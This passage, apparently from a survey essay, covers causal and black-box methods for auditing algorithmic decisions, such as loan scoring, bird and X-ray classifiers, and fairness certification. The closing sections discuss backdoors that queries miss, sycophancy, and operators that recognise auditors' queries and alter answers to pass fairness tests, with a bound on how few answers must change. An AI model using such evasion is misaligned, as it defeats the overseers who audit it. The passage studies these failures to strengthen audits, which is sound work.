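More data would not help, because two different stories lead to the same log. In the original story, gender affects where people live, and the postcode affects the decision. In the other, the bank gets its customers through two employers. A shipyard supplies 60% of them. Two thirds of these are men, and all of them live in postcode A, next to the yard. A hospital supplies the other 40%, of whom a quarter are men, and all of them live elsewhere. Gender has no effect on where anyone lives in this story. The employer determines both an applicant's likely gender and their postcode, so the employer is a hidden confounder of gender and the decision. As before, 40% of applicants are men from A, 20% are women from A, 10% are men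 from elsewhere and 30% are women from elsewhere.

If the log did include the postcode, FCI would return

gender ◦–◦ postcode ◦→ decision ←◦ income

The auditor could then add that postcodes don't cause gender, which puts an arrowhead at the postcode end of the first link. This is enough for FCI to turn the next circle into a tail:

gender ◦→ postcode → decision ←◦ income

To see why, suppose that the postcode and the decision were associated only through a hidden common cause. The postcode would then be a collider between gender and that cause, so gender and the decision would be independent until the auditor fixed the postcode. In the log, they are instead dependent until the postcode is fixed and independent afterwards. Gender also makes the arrow from postcode to decision visible, so the auditor can rule out hidden confounding between the postcode and the decision.

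The circle at gender remains. To remove it in the same way, the auditor would need a recorded variable that influences gender and has no other connection with the decision. Such a variable is hard to think of, as it is for ethnicity and most other attributes that people are born with. This seriously limits discrimination audits, where the sensitive attribute is usually the feature of most interest. Sani and colleagues accept that FCI may give only weak results. They argue that if the data can't rule out confounding anywhere, the analysis supports only negative conclusions but has not failed.

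### The shapes simulation

Sani and colleagues tested the method on a classifier whose causes they already knew. They generated black-and-white images with some mixture of circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars, plus random noise in the pixels. Each image had a true label, which was 1 for 40% of images and 0 for the rest. Their formulas give the following probabilities:

| Shape | Depends on | Probability that it appears |
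|---|---|---|
| Circle | Nothing | 25% |
| Vertical bar | Label | 76% if the label is 1, 24% if it is 0 |
| Horizontal bar | Label, vertical bar | From 7% (label 0, no vertical bar) to 89% (label 1, vertical bar) |
| Triangle | Circle, horizontal bar | From 12% (neither) to 82% (both) |

The classifier had two stages. A neural network detected the shapes, and a logistic regression, trained on 20,000 images, predicted the label from the shapes detected. The researchers included the second stage so that they could read off what the output depends on. Its weights were 1.56 for horizontal bars, 1.28 for vertical bars, 0.09 for circles and 0.07 for triangles, with a constant of −1.83. The prediction is 1 if the constant plus the weights of the shapes present is above zero, which happens only when both bars are present. The weights for circles and triangles are too small to change the result. The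 classifier's accuracy was about 78%.

Triangles still look important. Given the probabilities above, the classifier outputs 1 for about 62% of images with a triangle and 22% of images without one. The percentages differ because horizontal bars make triangles more likely and are also necessary for an output of 1.

The researchers then left horizontal bars off the list of features, to imitate an expert who had overlooked them, and ran FCI on circles, triangles, vertical bars and the output. The graph contained triangle ↔ output and vertical bar ◦→ output. These edges correctly imply that triangles are not a cause of the output, that vertical bars may be one, and that something that affects the output is missing from the list.

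FCI could rule out triangles as a cause only because the list included circles, which are unrelated to the output. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles affected the output, the share of 1s would differ between images with and without circles. The share is about 36% in both groups, so triangles can't be a cause unless two effects happen to cancel.

The circle and the output are both linked to the triangle, but they are independent of each other when nothing is held fixed. Step 2 of PC, which FCI shares, therefore puts an arrowhead at the triangle on both links. The background knowledge puts another at the output, so the link between the triangle and the output has two arrowheads. This means they have a hidden common cause, which here is the horizontal bar. The general principle is old, and *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables* (2013) also describes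 how to tell from observed variables alone that one thing does not cause another, even when some variables are hidden.

Vertical bars keep their circle mark because no shape on the list resolves it in the way that circles resolve the mark on triangles. Both readings of the mark are true here. Vertical bars affect the output, and they also share a hidden common cause with it, the true label, which affects the vertical bars directly and the output through the horizontal bars.

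The simulation shows that the method can work, but its success depended on a lucky choice of features. If the researchers had also left out circles, FCI could not have ruled out triangles and would have marked them as a possible cause.

### Birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues also tried the method on two classifiers of real images, the first of which sorts birds. They started from a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. They merged some of the species into nine groups, such as gulls and woodpeckers, discarded the rest, and evened out the group sizes, which left 3,538 images. They also merged the attributes into 26, for example by combining four questions about the pattern on a bird's back into one. After training, a standard image network, ResNet18, classified 87% of test images correctly.

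They ran FCI on the 26 attributes and the network's output, then repeated this on 50 resamples, which are datasets drawn at random from the original so that some images appear more than once and others not at all. For each attribute, they counted how often FCI drew → or ◦→ from it to the output, and used this frequency as a rough measure of confidence that the attribute is a cause or possible cause.

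The second classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers took 120 images that a radiologist had marked as pneumonia and 120 controls whose radiology reports mentioned no findings, then dropped one image because of missing information. For the features, they used software to extract seven findings from the reports. The network classified about 75% of test images correctly. Over 100 resamples, FCI most consistently identified atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), infiltration (a substance such as fluid or pus in the lung tissue) and effusion (fluid around the lungs) as possible causes. It seldom identified masses or nodules.

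Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because doctors associate the three findings with pneumonia, but that association doesn't show what the network responds to. The choice of controls makes this harder to determine. Their reports contain none of the seven findings, so every image with a finding in this dataset is a pneumonia image. A network that told the groups apart by something else, such as the type of scanner, would also produce outputs that correlate with the findings. FCI should then draw ↔ or ◦→. The researchers' count includes ◦→, so it could be high even if the correlation came from a hidden common cause and the findings had no effect on the output.

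A different problem affects the bird results, which changed between versions of the paper. In the 2020 version, with 40 resamples, size ranked first at 82.5%, followed by bill length and bill shape at 62.5% each and eye colour at 57.5%. The final version, with 50 resamples and a different test threshold, ranks wing shape and wing pattern highest.

The threshold sets how strong the evidence of dependence must be before FCI keeps a link. In 2020 it was 0.00001, so FCI dropped a link unless chance would produce the association less than once in 100,000 tries. A draft from 2023 used 50 resamples, like the final version, but kept the old threshold, and its leading attributes were size, eye colour and bill shape. The change in the leading attributes therefore seems to come from the threshold, not the number of resamples. The network's reported accuracy was the same in 2020 and 2023, to two decimal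 places.

The 2020 figures are also odd because the other 22 attributes all have a frequency of exactly 52.5%, or 21 resamples out of 40. That would be a remarkable coincidence if FCI had chosen each of them independently. More likely, it linked every attribute to the output in 21 resamples and none of these 22 in the other 19. If so, only those 19 resamples distinguished between attributes. Size was a possible cause in 12 of them, bill length and bill shape in four each, and eye colour in two.

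One auditor could thus report that the bird classifier relies on size, while another, using the same method on the same kind of data with one setting changed, finds that it relies on wings. Resampling doesn't protect against this, because every resample uses the same threshold. The sensible remedy is to run the analysis at several thresholds and report only the features it identifies at every one. By this standard, the bird study gives little support to any particular ranking. The X-ray study does better, since its three leading findings were the same in 2023 and 2025, though the objection about the controls still applies.

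### Highlighted regions and direct edits

Sani and colleagues compare their graphs with the results of SHAP and another popular tool, LIME. LIME explains each decision by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that case. For an image, it highlights the patches that counted for or against the label. SHAP similarly assigns credit to pixels.

On the bird photographs, both tools highlighted roughly the bird. An auditor learns that the network responds to the bird and not to the branch, but can't tell whether the wing's shape or its pattern matters, because both are in the same place. X-rays pose the same difficulty, since effusion and pneumothorax (air around the lung) may affect the same part of the chest. Each highlighted image also explains only one decision, so it is hard to generalise from a collection of them to the network's overall behaviour.

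These are fair criticisms of LIME and SHAP on pixels, but they don't show that an auditor needs causal discovery. FCI could separate wing shape from wing pattern because people had labelled both, as Sani and colleagues acknowledge. A table of correlations between those labels and the output would separate them too. FCI also offers a way to tell causes from features that are merely associated with the output. The shapes simulation is the only one of the three experiments that can test whether it succeeds, because the right answer is known.

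Defenders of query experiments have a more basic reply, which is that an auditor who can edit a feature should edit it and see what happens. Sani and colleagues mention two audits that worked this way. In one, researchers compared the same photographs of skin with and without violet markings, and found that the markings affected whether a commercial network classified a lesion as cancerous. In the other, users noticed that Google's image-labelling service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", and a similar picture with a light-skinned hand "electronic device". After a crude edit lightened the skin in the first picture, the label changed to "monocular". Neither audit needed a PAG, and Sani and colleagues concede that simulated interventions may be more informative than observation alone.

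Later work has made such edits systematic. *OCCAM* (2026) describes a method that removes one concept at a time from an image, measures how the classifier's scores change, and combines the results over many images. The method requires only query access. An auditor using it could have removed the triangles from the shape images and seen that the output stayed the same, without needing circles.

The reply is weaker when nobody can make the edit. An auditor may have a file of old images and outputs but no way to submit new images, and FCI can work with such a file. Some features are also hard to change on their own. Changing a bird's size in a photograph changes how much of the background is visible, and it isn't obvious what an X-ray would look like if the same patient's lung had not collapsed.

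Editing can also support discovery. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, study language models that classify texts, and use edits to produce better data for a discovery algorithm. The model first classifies a set of texts. It then proposes concepts that distinguish the classes and records which classes each concept supports in each text. When the classes are migraine, sinusitis and influenza, for example, one concept is sensitivity to light.

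Next, the model rewrites the texts to change one concept at a time. For example, a complaint about a headache that gets worse in the light might become one about a headache that began this morning. The method keeps a rewritten text only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did. It then edits the result again, for 11 rounds, which produces combinations of concepts that were rare or absent in the original texts. Finally, a constraint-based algorithm that allows for feedback loops learns a graph over the concepts and the output. Like Sani and colleagues, the researchers impose as background knowledge that the output does not cause any of the concepts.

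They applied this to three models and three tasks. The models relied on similar concepts for synthetic, highly structured texts, but each relied on its own concepts for natural texts. There is no correct graph to compare the learned graphs with, so they checked whether each variable's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do, and found that they do.

For an audit, the main weakness is that the model under study names the concepts, judges which texts contain them, and writes the edits. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues chose this design because they want to know how the model itself perceives the texts. An auditor unwilling to rely on the model's own judgments would need people, or at least a different model, to label the texts and check the edits.

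## The view that an audit needs a causal model of the applicants

Even with the postcode in the log, FCI couldn't determine whether gender influences where people live or the two merely share a hidden cause. On the third view, an auditor looking for discrimination has to settle this question. Discrimination happens to people, so the auditor has to know how a sensitive attribute shapes the inputs that reach the system, and that requires a causal model of the applicants as well as the bank.

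### Two stories with the same answers

The log is still consistent with both explanations. Either gender influences where applicants live, or their employer (the shipyard or the hospital) determines both their likely gender and their postcode.

| | Gender influences postcode | Employer influences both |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, men | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate, women | 70% | 70% |
| Effect of the gender field | None | None |
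| Effect of changing the postcode field to A | 50 points | 50 points |
| Effect of actual gender | 20 points | None |

The auditor can't tell the stories apart by querying the system, because the bank uses the same rule in both. The evidence would have to come from data about the applicants. If the auditor learned where they work and found that men and women with the same employer live in the same places, the second story would look right.

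Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, describe a similar case about hiring. A company hires only highly educated people. In the society they imagine, education makes people less religious, and religious people live closer to places of worship. The company uses neither religion nor address, but the hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ by 100 percentage points, and a rejected applicant sues. An expert witness computes six established causal measures, including Quantitative Input Influence, and all are zero because religion has no effect on who gets the job.

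Zhang and Bareinboim therefore divide a gap into three parts: the direct effect of the sensitive attribute, its indirect effect through other things it influences, and a "spurious" part that comes from common causes. All 20 points at the bank are indirect in the first story and spurious in the second. They still count the spurious part as discrimination, and their example is redlining, in which lenders deny services to areas with a different ethnic make-up from others. So a causal effect of zero would not clear the bank, because the gap would have a different explanation, which the bank might be unable to justify.

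### A scheme for a regulator

*On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (Chockler and Halpern, 2022) works out what a regulator would have to do to certify a bank's lending software. The regulator can query the software, and the bank discloses what data it collects, where the data come from (such as an application form or social media), which inputs its model uses, and the rule that turns the data into inputs. The bank can keep the rest of the model secret, but it must ask applicants for their sensitive attributes so that the regulator can look for proxies.

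The rule matters because a bank could hide a sensitive attribute in an input that looks unrelated to it. In Chockler and Halpern's example, the bank converts salaries from many currencies into its own units and changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, and the model can use the last digit to determine the applicant's gender.

The bank may ask the regulator to treat some inputs as allowed, meaning that the decision may depend on them even though they correlate with a sensitive attribute. It would have to argue business necessity, as employers do in US discrimination cases. Salary could plausibly be allowed. A harder case is a state government that prefers graduates of prestigious universities because such graduates have done well in the past. This preference puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. Chockler and Halpern leave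 such decisions to the regulator and expect lawsuits over them.

All other inputs have to pass a proxy test. Knowing them must not help to predict a sensitive attribute beyond what the allowed inputs already reveal. The regulator compares two probabilities and divides the difference by the attribute's standard deviation:

|P(attribute given allowed inputs) − P(attribute given allowed and other inputs)| / standard deviation < ε

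where ε is a threshold the regulator picks. Suppose that the regulator allows income but not postcode, and that half the applicants are women, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Income reveals nothing about gender, but 75% of the applicants from outside A are women. The difference is 0.25, or half a standard deviation, and the bank fails at any threshold up to 0.5.

The regulator has to test inputs in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose men and women are equally likely to own pets, but pet ownership is associated with a high salary among men and not among women. Then pet ownership doesn't help predict gender on its own, but it does when combined with salary.

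Finally, the regulator checks fairness. She changes the sensitive attributes in an applicant's data, recomputes the model's inputs with the bank's rule, and restores the allowed inputs to their original values. The system is fair if this never changes the decision for any possible applicant. Most causal definitions only require the probabilities to be equal, but Chockler and Halpern want the system to be fair to each person.

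The bank in the loan example would pass this last check because it takes postcodes straight from the form, so changing an applicant's gender in the data doesn't change the postcode. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case, in which a system learns from social media which religious holidays people celebrate. Changing the entry for religion doesn't change what anyone posted, so only the proxy test can find the problem. That test gives the same result whether gender influences the postcode or an employer influences both. The scheme can therefore detect the bank's use of a proxy without a causal model of its customers, but it needs data about them that queries to the bank would not supply.

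### How permission can make a fair system unfair

A system often looks fairer as the regulator allows more inputs, but Chockler and Halpern give an example in which it looks less fair. A bank's rule sets both salary and a measure of impulsivity to low for women and high for men. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity.

| Applicant | Salary | Impulsivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
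| Woman | Low | Low | Approve |
| Man | High | High | Approve |
| Woman changed to man, salary held fixed | Low | High | Refuse |

If the regulator allows neither input, both change along with gender, everyone gets a loan, and the system is fair. If she allows salary, she has to hold it fixed when she changes a woman's gender. The result is the refusal in the last row, so the system is unfair, although the bank hasn't changed it.

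The last row shows that gender enters the decision twice, in opposite directions, and that the two effects cancel, even though the man it describes can't exist under the bank's rule. The bank would not have got its certificate in either case. If the regulator allows neither input, both fail the proxy test because they reveal an applicant's gender. If she allows salary, the system fails the fairness check.

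### Why certification is hard and one complaint is easy

Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether a system is fair is co-NP-complete. A counterexample to fairness is an applicant whose decision depends on a sensitive attribute. Roughly, the result means that a counterexample is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every system.

The proof builds a bank around a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. The application form has one field for each variable and one for gender. The bank approves every man, and approves a woman only if her entries make the formula true. The bank is fair exactly when the formula is true for all 2ⁿ possible sets of entries. A fast method for certifying every bank could therefore also recognise every formula that is always true, and computer scientists know of no fast method for doing that.

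Checking a single applicant is much easier. The regulator tries every combination of sensitive attributes on that person's data, which takes ten queries for two genders and five ethnic groups. She can handle a complaint this way, or repeat the check on a large sample of applicants. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs can receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different forms, but only those that real people submit matter to her. As with random pairs of queries, the sample can miss a rare effect. Even if no decision changes for 300 applicants, a rule could still affect 1% of people.

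Chockler and Halpern are less sure about the proxy test. They believe machine learning could make it fast enough, but they leave this to later work. They also worry that a bank with better software than the regulator's could find proxies that the regulator misses.

### Removing the information

The proxy test finds proxies but doesn't measure how much they affect the decision. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, measure this effect by editing the other inputs just enough that the sensitive attribute can't be predicted from them. They then run the edited data through the system and see how much its accuracy falls, or how many of its decisions change.

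In the bank example, the auditor would, on paper, move a quarter of the men who live in A out of A and a third of the women who live elsewhere into it. Then 60% of each group would live in A, so postcode would no longer predict gender. Half of the people moved have low incomes, so 10% of all men would lose their loans and 10% of all women would gain one. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 80%.

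Adler and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with three equivalent features, A, B and C, where B is twice A and C is minus A. A decision tree used only A and classified every case correctly. Removing the information in either B or C lowered its accuracy to 53%. An earlier method that measured only direct influence gave B and C no weight.

The method edits one input at a time, so a combination of edited inputs may still reveal the attribute, and Adler and colleagues don't promise to remove all of the attribute's influence. The method also measures information, not causation, so the result for the bank would be the same in both stories. This suits an auditor who only wants to know how much the proxy matters, but not one who wants to know the effect of being a woman.

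### Choosing the comparison person

Someone who claims discrimination has to be compared with someone else, whom lawyers call the comparator. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024) distinguish two ways of choosing one. For example, Clara is a researcher who was denied tenure with 12 publications. One way is to compare her with Mike, who also had 12 and was also denied tenure, which suggests that the university treated her fairly. The other takes into account that Clara is a mother and that motherhood tends to reduce how much women in academia publish. It compares her with Vincent, who got tenure with 18 publications and may be closer to what Clara would have been as a man.

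Mike differs from Clara only in the sensitive attribute (*ceteris paribus*, all else being equal). Vincent also differs in what the attribute influenced (*mutatis mutandis*, with the necessary changes). A paired query that changes only the gender field always picks someone like Mike. To find Vincent, the auditor needs a causal model, and uses it in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer from Clara's record the background factors that are particular to her.
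2. Action: set her gender to male in the model.
3. Prediction: recompute everything that gender influences, keeping her background factors.

*Counterfactual fairness* requires the same decision for a person and for the version of that person produced by step 3. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) contrasts it with *path-specific fairness*, which permits an attribute to affect the decision through some routes but not others. If gender influences the postcode, the bank violates counterfactual fairness. It also violates path-specific fairness unless there is a good reason to permit the route through the postcode.

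Counterfactuals about individuals also require a more detailed model than averages do. The loan model gives the share of men and of women who live in A, but not which women would live there if they were men. If every woman in A would still live there as a man, 20% of women would get a different decision, always an approval instead of a refusal. If instead half of the women in A would live elsewhere as men, and every woman from elsewhere would live in A, 40% would get a different decision: 30% would gain a loan and 10% would lose one. The average effect is 20 percentage points in both cases, and even an experiment that assigned gender at random could not show which case is true.

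Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both comparators on data about 21,790 law school applicants. Their simulated school admits people whose weighted sum of grades and test scores exceeds a cutoff. For each non-white applicant, one method looks for similar white applicants, while the other first uses a causal model to work out what the applicant's grades and scores would have been as a white person. With groups of 100 similar applicants, the method without the causal model finds 64 cases of racial discrimination, and the method with it finds 400. For gender, they find 258 and 296 cases.

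The 64 cases are puzzling because the school never looks at race, so a white applicant with the same grades and score would get the same decision. The method seems to find these cases because its comparators are similar to the applicant rather than identical. Consistent with this, the number of cases rises from 40 to 108 as the groups grow from 25 to 500 and include less similar people. An auditor with query access could avoid the problem by submitting an exact copy of the application. That wouldn't work for the 400 cases, which depend on the causal model of how race affects grades and scores.

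### Learning the part of the graph that matters

A model of the applicants has to come from somewhere. Learning a whole graph with PC or FCI takes many tests, and the result may be unstable. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, learn only the part around the decision. Their method, LD3, asks whether the sensitive attribute is a direct cause of the outcome. On the loan log it would work like this:

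1. It discards variables that are unrelated to both gender and the decision, and those related to the decision only through gender. There are none here.
2. It sets aside variables that are independent of gender until the decision is fixed. Income is one, because successful women are more likely than successful men to have a high income.
3. It tests whether each remaining variable still helps to predict the decision once all the others are fixed. The postcode does, so it is a direct cause. Income then passes a similar test.
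4. It tests whether gender and the decision are independent once the postcode is fixed. They are, so there is no direct discrimination.

This takes at most five tests per variable and one at the end, whereas the number of tests in PC can grow exponentially. LD3 assumes that the outcome doesn't cause any recorded variable and that the log contains all of the outcome's direct causes. Other variables may be hidden. If the bank's log left out the postcode, LD3 would find that gender and the decision are dependent, with nothing in the log to explain the dependence, and would wrongly report direct discrimination.

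Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In data on 6,150 people, LD3 detected a direct effect of race on the risk score. It also identified juvenile offences as a cause of the score at all three significance levels they tried, which matches the developer's description. PC and another local method did not identify juvenile offences as a cause at any of those levels. In data on more than 40,000 patients waiting for liver transplants in the US, LD3 detected a direct effect of sex on who received one. PC needed at least 479 times as many tests on these data, and its results included weight as a cause of sex.

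LD3 is clearly the better algorithm here, but its speed is better established than its findings of discrimination. COMPAS uses other factors too, and if the data omit one that is related to race, the apparent direct effect may be spurious, as it is when the postcode is missing. Maasch and colleagues call their results preliminary. They also acknowledge that LD3 can't distinguish a variable influenced by the sensitive attribute from one that shares a cause with the attribute. It would return the same answer for both stories about the bank, so it doesn't settle the question that made a model of the applicants seem necessary.

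### Declaring the graph

If data can't determine the causal structure, someone can specify it. In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) designed a test for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of specific information from a trained model. Their example is a lender that must stop using applicants' precise location. Its model no longer receives the location but still receives commuting distance, which changes when an applicant moves.

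CAFÉ requires only the model's predictions, some data about people, and a declared graph of what the feature influences. It changes the feature, recomputes the inputs downstream of it while keeping each person's deviations from the norm, and queries the model with the new inputs. This is the *mutatis mutandis* comparison, applied to many people. CAFÉ also changes the feature alone to measure its direct influence, and can follow one route at a time to find which input carries the rest of the influence.

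Mazhar and Galhotra retrained an income predictor on the Adult census data without the sex column. Every test that changed only that column showed no influence. CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of sex remained, because the model still received a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife. The only causal graph they supplied was a rough ordering of the variables, from demographics to working hours, in which each variable could influence all later ones.

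The 94% depends on that order, and there is no known true value to compare it with. On two benchmark networks with known answers, CAFÉ caught all 120 models in which some influence remained and raised no false alarms on 30 clean ones. When Mazhar and Galhotra declared an arrow that didn't exist, it raised false alarms on 93% of the clean models in one network and 80% in the other. They regard this as failing safe, because a false alarm leads to a review. For the bank, though, a false arrow from gender to postcode would turn the second story into the first. Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge this, and argue that every such test makes causal assumptions, so it is better to write them down where others can dispute them.

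Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that an operator, such as a bank, publish a causal graph before it deploys a system and mark each path from the sensitive attribute to the decision as allowed or disallowed. The Causal Harm Rate is the share of people whose decision would change if a change in the attribute took effect only along the disallowed paths. They suggest a limit of 5%.

They tested it on 10,000 synthetic credit applicants, modelled on statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The rate was zero when gender acted only through allowed variables and 0.430 when the system penalised women directly. It was 0.386 in a third version, where the system penalised people over 55 as a proxy for gender. That last figure is hard to interpret, because their equations draw age independently of gender, so a penalty for age shouldn't be an effect of gender.

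In the version with the direct penalty, leaving the arrow from gender to the decision out of the published graph lowered the rate from 0.430 to 0.012, well under the limit. A bank that discriminates could therefore pass by publishing a graph that omits the discrimination. An auditor with query access could detect this omission by changing the gender field, but queries would not help if the missing arrow ran from gender to postcode.

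### Can anyone change gender and nothing else?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject an assumption made by everyone discussed so far in this section, that it makes sense to change a person's gender in a model and trace the effects. Causal models require modularity, which means that it must be possible to change one mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social categories don't meet this requirement, because many of the supposed effects of a category are part of what it is.

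Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an analogy. They argue that attending Mass on Sunday is part of what makes up Catholicism, rather than a cause or effect of being Catholic. A causal diagram with an arrow between the two would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue while "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects. They make the same argument about sex, using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that people's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means as a social status, and is the reason to worry about discrimination in the first place. They propose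 replacing diagrams of what a category causes with diagrams of what makes it up, which people could then debate.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that even an imaginary change to a person's race is undefined until someone says what it includes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise insists that one must specify what a social category is before discussing its effects. This differs from an older objection, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarises as "no causation without manipulation", that race can't be a cause because nobody can change a person's race. The older objection is easier to answer, since researchers can't assign people to smoke either but can still estimate what smoking does.

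Some replies replace the category with something easier to change. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, list three candidates from earlier work: how others perceive a person's race, the signals of race that a decision-maker receives, and the separate components that make up race. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) builds on the idea of perception and asks researchers to specify what changes and when. These replies suit an auditor who sends queries, because the auditor can edit a signal such as the name on a CV. They don't help with the effect of actual gender on where people live, which happens long before the bank receives any information about them.

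Other replies keep the category but change how the model treats it. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep all the causal laws fixed and explain a different attribute by a different background. They therefore don't need modularity. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept the criticism of comparators like Mike, but see it as a reason to use comparators like Vincent rather than give up on causal models.

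Mossé and colleagues give the most direct answer, comparing race to a colour. If a bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, we can correctly say that crimson caused the peck and also that red did. Red is a coarser description of the same fact, so it would be a mistake to put both in one model and try to change one without the other. Similarly, race can be a coarse description of things such as ancestry, appearance and social position. Changing someone's race in the model means changing enough of these, and the effect is well defined if every way of doing so leads to roughly the same outcome.

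This preserves the causal question, but the auditor still has to decide which attributes belong to the category, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a moral judgement. The decision matters for the bank even in the story where gender had no effect. Most of the shipyard's workers are men, and most of the hospital's are women. If shipbuilding counts as men's work and nursing as women's, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could say that the employer is part of what gender means in that town, not a separate cause. Changing an applicant's gender would then mean changing their employer, which would change their postcode, and some or all of the 20 points would again be an effect of gender.

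## The view that queries alone cannot support an audit

Experiments on inputs, graphs over features, and causal models of the applicants all use the system's answers to the auditor as evidence. Some researchers think these answers are not enough for an audit even when the operator is honest. A more serious objection is that a dishonest operator that knows which queries come from the auditor can answer them differently from everyone else's.

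### Five limits of black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list five limits:

1. Nobody can try every input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss rare failures, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes what a model does).
2. Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it.
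3. Results depend on which queries the auditor picks, and may mislead. A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination and still be biased in its reasoning, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs to it.
4. Methods that explain decisions from queries alone are often unreliable, and many fail to identify which inputs cause the output.
5. Queries can reveal a problem but offer little help in fixing it.

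mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a professional auditor of algorithms, rejects the whole list. Its main argument is that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where or why. The second, fourth and fifth limits are then true but harmless. Repairs are a job for engineers, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. On the third limit, the post argues that a system's reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests. On the first, the author doesn't guess at inputs, but uses all the recorded decisions available.

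Recorded decisions work well for checking whether a bank approves men and women at different rates. They are less useful for causal questions, because their features are correlated and they contain only cases that have already come up. If the bank's system refused everyone who worked for one small firm, and nobody from that firm had applied yet, the records would not show it.

The fourth limit does not apply to pairs of forms that differ in only one field, if the bank answers honestly and treats each form separately.

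The first limit is harder to answer. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Even if the decision stayed the same within each of 300 pairs of applications, the system could still have a backdoor that affects one case in a million.

With white-box access, auditors have more ways to look for such failures. They can calculate which small changes to an input would move the output most, and follow them towards a failure. They can also train the model a little further to see whether dormant abilities return, or study its internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its users' biases. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering in them. One with white-box access could also try to train a classifier to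 predict from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect.

They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the operator's own tests. To protect trade secrets, they suggest that auditors run white-box tests on the operator's servers without being able to copy the model. Alternatively, auditors could work at the operator's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already see confidential records under legal duties of secrecy.

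### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur partly agree with this view. They regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit and expect that auditors will often need to supplement it. But they argue that it is the most flexible form of access, and the least ambiguous because the results come from the model in use. The auditor can test situations that have not come up yet and reuse the same test after the operator replaces the model.

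Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much access it needs beyond queries. The auditor states the requirement, the assumptions and the acceptable rate of false alarms, then works out whether queries can supply the evidence. Queries are probably enough to measure the selection rates in a New York bias audit if the auditor has a suitable sample of applicants. An audit of whether someone's data still influences a model after it was supposed to be removed may need more access.

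Cen and Alur also compare auditing software with auditing a hiring panel. They write that panel members can pretend to prefer candidates they would never hire, whereas the results of a black-box audit of an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor and the public get their answers from the same system, and Cen and Alur leave ensuring this to future work.

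### Operators that know who is asking

Operators often know when an audit is under way, because regulators announce it or send their queries through an interface the operator built for them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself, and deleted what it found. The library then gave the regulators a false impression of how well Meta was dealing with scams.

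Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only one channel to the system cannot detect tailored answers that meet the fairness threshold. Suppose the bank, whose real gap is 20 points, sends the auditor a set of answers with a gap of five. A bank with a real gap of five points could have sent the same answers, so the auditor would have to reach the same conclusion about both banks. More queries don't help, because the operator controls the answers to those too. The argument resembles the impossibility theorems for systems that an auditor cannot reset.

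The operator may not have to alter many answers. Godinot and colleagues show that the number is at least

(gap − tolerance) × number of people in the smaller group

Suppose the auditor sends the bank 400 applications, half of them from women, and tolerates a gap of ten points. If the bank's gap is 20 points, it would have to alter at least (0.20 − 0.10) × 200 = 20 answers, or 5% of the total, to pass. If its gap were only one point above the tolerance, altering two answers might be enough.

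### Why cleverly chosen queries may not help

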